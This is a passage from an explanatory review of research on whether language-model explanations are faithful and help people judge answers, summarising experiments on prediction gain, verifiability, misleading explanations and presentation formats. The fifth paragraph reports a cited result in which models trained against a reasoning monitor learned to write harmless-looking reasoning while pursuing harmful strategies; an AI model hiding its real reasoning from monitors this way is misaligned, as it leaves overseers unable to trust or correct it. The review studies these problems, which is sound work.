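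For their experiment, they used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two characteristics. A model judged the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

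If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33 percent. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Most of this gain doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced the model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the predictors kept 88 to 95 percent of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. Any sensible argument for a diagnosis evidently helps to predict similar diagnoses. Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged self-knowledge. It could also arise if a model makes up its reasons after answering, because the same tendencies would shape both.

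The test can also make an explanation look worse than it is. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect account of one answer can't always predict the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites this variability as one reason existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. Mayne and colleagues estimate that it limited the possible gain to 78 percent for one model and 91 percent for another. Both models scored about 35 percent, so variability accounts for only part of the shortfall.

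Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It continued straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The gain was much lower on such dilemmas (6 percent) than on diagnosing diabetes (43 percent).

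These results support using explanations as evidence about a model, but a user can't tell from an average gain whether a particular explanation is misleading. The models had no obvious reason to hide how they decided, and Mayne and colleagues leave open what happens when models do have a reason. Barez and colleagues cite a cautionary result from Baker and colleagues, who made a monitor's judgement of the reasoning part of the reward during training. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

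## Studies of people judging answers with and without the reasoning

Mayne and colleagues measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's next answer. Users usually have a more immediate need to decide whether the current answer is right. To test whether reasoning helps with this, researchers show people some answers alone and others with an explanation, then count how many right answers people accept and how many wrong ones they reject. Researchers need both counts because an explanation that simply makes people more trusting raises the first count and lowers the second.

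### When an explanation makes the answer easier to verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help with such decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. One of their examples is a program that decides whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If it only answers "yes", a person has to solve the maze or trust the program. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall.

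How much a drawn path helps people check an answer depends on the question. A path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no other path. One path can't show which of three exits is closest, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need the shortest path to each.

The same kind of explanation can also let readers verify one answer but not another. If a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that states this in a trusted source, the reader doesn't need to read further. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlight may still be faithful, since the praise may be what led the program to its answer. Fok and Weld therefore argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness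 matters less than whether people can verify the answer.

Their aim is *complementary performance*, where a person and a program together do better than either alone. Suppose a person is right 80 percent of the time and a program only 10 percent, but its explanations let the person recognize every right answer. The person accepts those and solves the rest alone:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies and judge that the explanation enabled verification in five of them. In all five, people working with the program outperformed both the person alone and the program alone. In the other 24, people working with the program did so in only three, and in those three they also did so without the explanation.

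The match is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were published. Many of the 24 studies also concern predictions that no explanation could verify, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Later experiments on language models are a better test because they use questions with definite answers.

### Explanations that make people agree

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. The questions came from books of surprising facts, and the team kept only those that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web. The table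 gives the share of questions participants answered correctly.

| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether Theta was right or wrong, while sources alone made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Averaged equally over the two cases, people's accuracy was 47.7 percent with an explanation and 52.6 percent with sources. Copying every answer from Theta would have scored 50 percent.

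Few real systems are wrong half the time, and how much people should rely on a system depends on how often it is wrong. Fok and Weld argue that people's reliance should be judged by whether it was a sensible strategy, not by whether a particular answer was right. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have scored about 74 percent with an explanation and sources and 69 percent with sources alone, compared with 90 percent if they had copied every answer.

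Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly in 30.3 percent of cases when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7 percent when it was consistent. They still sided with Theta in about 70 percent of the cases with a contradiction, even though the explanation contained evidence against its answer. With no explanation, they were right in about 27 percent of cases, so a contradictory explanation was little better than none.

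Sources were useful mainly to people who opened them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened sources gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to open them, so part of this difference may come from more careful people opening them more often. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links a model supplies.

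The length of an explanation can affect trust too. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. In one experiment, some answers came with a long explanation and others with only a short statement, such as "I am not sure that the answer is A." People were more confident in answers with long explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with short statements, both barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

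The models' internal probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had information that their explanations didn't convey. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the stated confidence matched the internal probability, people's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not.

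### Problems that readers can't solve

People who can solve a problem themselves may not need the explanation, which makes its effect hard to measure. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The third column of the table is calculated from the other two.

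| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements as people who read arguments for and against the answer. Those who read both sides were less willing to accept an answer, so they rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

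The paper also describes the full reasoning as increasing *false trust*, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but that share was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3 percent, and lower with the full reasoning, at 41.9 percent. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the gap between 53.8 and 60.4 percent could be due to chance. It is clearer that none of the explanations helped very much, since guessing would give 50 percent.

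### A score that doesn't reward agreement

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well explanations help a reader judge answers. A reader first judges each answer without the explanation, then a reader judges it with the explanation. The score, *balanced verifiability*, sorts the answers into four groups according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was right. It is the average, over the four groups, of the share of correct judgements made with the explanation:

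score = (group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) / 4

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a reader who accepts every answer without checking is right 90 percent of the time. The table shows this reader's score next to real results for DeepSeek-V3's explanations on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Group | Answer | First judgement | Reader who accepts everything | DeepSeek-V3's explanations |
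|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.263 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | 1 | 0.950 |
| 4 | Right | Right | 1 | 0.991 |
| Score | | | 0.50 | 0.569 |

The four groups count equally regardless of size, so accepting the 90 right answers can't make up for missing the 10 wrong ones. A reader who rejects everything also scores 0.50.

The readers of DeepSeek-V3's explanations did only slightly better. Once they had the explanation, they rejected only 26 percent of the wrong answers that the first judgement had correctly rejected. This resembles the earlier experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, in which models gave up right answers after reading corrupted reasoning.

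These readers were also language models, three small ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could write out their own reasoning before the first judgement, but when shown the explanation they had to reply immediately. Some of the correct rejections may therefore have disappeared because the readers could not work through the problem first, rather than because the explanation persuaded them.

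### Nineteen students and 40 questions

Zhu and colleagues chose this procedure because it best matched how people behaved in a small study. They recruited 19 university students who had passed a test in checking mathematical solutions. The study used 40 answers to competition problems, ten from each of the four groups. Each student judged eight answers without the explanation and eight with it. They had about three minutes per answer and no scratch paper or calculator.

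The students were right 83.6 percent of the time with the answer alone and 80.9 percent with the explanation. The 19 students each made eight judgements of each kind, so they got 127 and 123 right out of 152. A difference of four judgements is no evidence that explanations hurt, but it does suggest that they didn't help these students much, who could evidently work out most of the answers themselves.

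The model readers benefited much more from explanations when they had to reply immediately. Their accuracy was 55.0 percent with the answer alone and 84.8 percent with the explanation. When they could reason first, their accuracy was 85.0 percent without any explanation. The written solution apparently replaced their own reasoning, which is useful only if the solution is right.

Agreement between the model readers and the students was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5. The study covered only mathematics, so there is no comparable check on the model readers for factual questions.

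### Better models with less useful explanations

Zhu and colleagues next asked whether the usual ways of improving a model also improve its score. They followed two small open models through training. The *base model* has only learned to predict text. It then learns to imitate example responses, and after that to favour the kinds of responses people prefer. These are the results for Tulu 3.1, one of the two models, on GSM8K. The last column covers group 1, the wrong answers that the first judgement had accepted.

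| Stage | Right answers | Score | Group 1: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| After imitation | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 |
| Final model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 |

The final versions of both models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the base versions on all four question sets, so Zhu and colleagues' description of the score as stagnant is true only after the imitation stage. Preference training is more worrying because readers caught fewer of the remaining errors after it, even though it made Tulu's answers much more accurate. The researchers suspect that it makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. That would fit Kirchner and colleagues' finding that a model's solutions became harder for people to judge when they rewarded it only for correct answers.

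Among seven finished models from 2024 and 2025, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. On GSM8K, the small model OLMo 2 answered 75.4 percent correctly and scored 0.760, while Grok-4 answered 92.7 percent correctly and scored 0.627. The difference was almost entirely in the two groups of wrong answers. One exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 90.3 percent of a set of competition problems correctly and had the highest score on that set, 0.833.

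This comparison can make strong models look worse than they are. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are probably subtler than a weak model's and harder to spot, however clearly it explains its answers. Half of its score also depends on very few answers, since only about 4 percent of DeepSeek-V3's answers on GSM8K were wrong. This is still a real problem for users, because a strong model's wrong answers are rare and hard to recognize.

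### Rewriting the explanation

The team then rewrote explanations by three small models without changing the answers. Three of the rewrites changed only the style, by numbering the steps, using more formal language or removing repetition. On GSM8K, all three lowered the score for every model, by up to 0.08. On competition problems and factual questions, they raised some scores slightly and lowered others slightly.

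Adding doubt to the responses didn't help much either. Zhu and colleagues ranked the responses by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If the model's confidence had tracked its accuracy, rewriting only some of the responses should have worked best. In most cases, rewriting all or none of them worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

Steyvers and colleagues had more success with stated confidence, but their participants gave probabilities, which can shift a little in response to "I am somewhat sure", while Zhu and colleagues' readers had to answer yes or no. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which gives accurate wording more opportunity to help.

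Two methods that brought in new information raised the score. In the method for mathematics, a model compared the solution with several alternatives and then rewrote it to point out doubtful steps. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both sets of problems. Most of the improvement was on wrong answers. For OLMo 2 on GSM8K, the share of errors caught in group 1 rose from 52 to 69 percent.

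The same method was unreliable on factual questions, where it lowered one model's score by 0.07. For these questions, the team had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check every claim in the explanation. A note such as "this claim could not be verified" appeared next to each claim that failed the check. The score rose by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models on both sets of factual questions.

Zhu and colleagues call the stronger model an oracle, but it judged the claims without looking them up. It was also given the question and the full response, and could probably have answered many of the questions itself. The experiment therefore shows that readers use good fact-checking when they get it. It is less informative about cases where no better model can do the checking.

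### Does presentation change how many errors people catch?

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with the failure of restyling. In the study, 125 American undergraduates saw solutions to GSM8K problems in one of four formats with the same underlying reasoning. One format was plain text, and the other three were interactive: text that appears one step at a time, lines of simple code, and a diagram with arrows between the quantities. The interactive formats all had a summary of the problem's numbers beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour.

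| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column is weaker evidence than it appears. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent, more than any of the groups. A format could raise this figure just by making people suspicious. The second column is more convincing, since suspicion alone doesn't reveal which step is wrong. (The paper reports an identical overall test result for all three measures, which is presumably a mistake, but its separate comparisons also favour the interactive formats for finding the faulty step. The differences in time between formats could be due to chance.)

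Finding the faulty step is useful because the user can then tell the model what to fix. The online experiment in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how often people's feedback on a particular step leads the model to correct a wrong answer.

The subject doesn't explain why presentation helped in one study and not in the other, because restyling also failed on the maths problems in GSM8K. The difference in readers is a more likely reason. Colours and a summary make it easier for a student to remember what each number stands for while reading, but a language model has the whole text available at once and gains nothing from colours. The changes also differed, since Zhou and colleagues displayed fixed content in new ways, while Zhu and colleagues had a small language model rewrite the text, which could have obscured a clue to the error.

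More structure doesn't always help human readers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare reasoning written by GPT-5 in six formats, including a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller questions. The problems came from GSM8K, HotpotQA and a set of logic puzzles. People preferred the plans and the smaller questions, but they were better at finding deliberately inserted errors in the plain chains. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they showed high trust but little willingness to check.

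This study used a separately written text for each format, so the formats could differ in content as well as layout. The two studies suggest that seeing the relevant numbers helps people, while dividing the reasoning into labelled parts may only make it look better organized. A test to settle this would give people and model readers the same restyled solutions, half of them right and half wrong.

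### Sums on the page and facts elsewhere

A grade-school mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it. If a solution includes the step 17 × 20 = 350, a reader can redo the multiplication, and two solutions with different answers can't both be right. Comparing solutions can therefore expose a mistake without outside help.

A factual explanation is different because its premises are claims about the world. Someone who reads that Brazil has 213 million people and South America 430 million can calculate that Brazil has about half the total, but needs a source, or a checker who knows the facts, to tell whether the two figures are accurate. Several alternative explanations may not help, since a model can repeat the same false belief in all of them.

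People can check a factual step almost as easily as a sum when the source is on the screen. HotpotQA supplies paragraphs with its questions, and in Schuff and colleagues' small study, people were better at judging answers when the model more consistently marked the sentences it relied on. For HotpotQA, Lim and colleagues could insert factual errors cleanly, without also changing the paragraphs, in only two of the six formats.

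Showing all the steps is not enough if the reader can't follow them. Palod and colleagues also used mathematics and science exam problems, and they showed one group of high-school graduates the model's complete reasoning. A physicist could have checked much of it by hand, but this group accepted more than half of the wrong answers.
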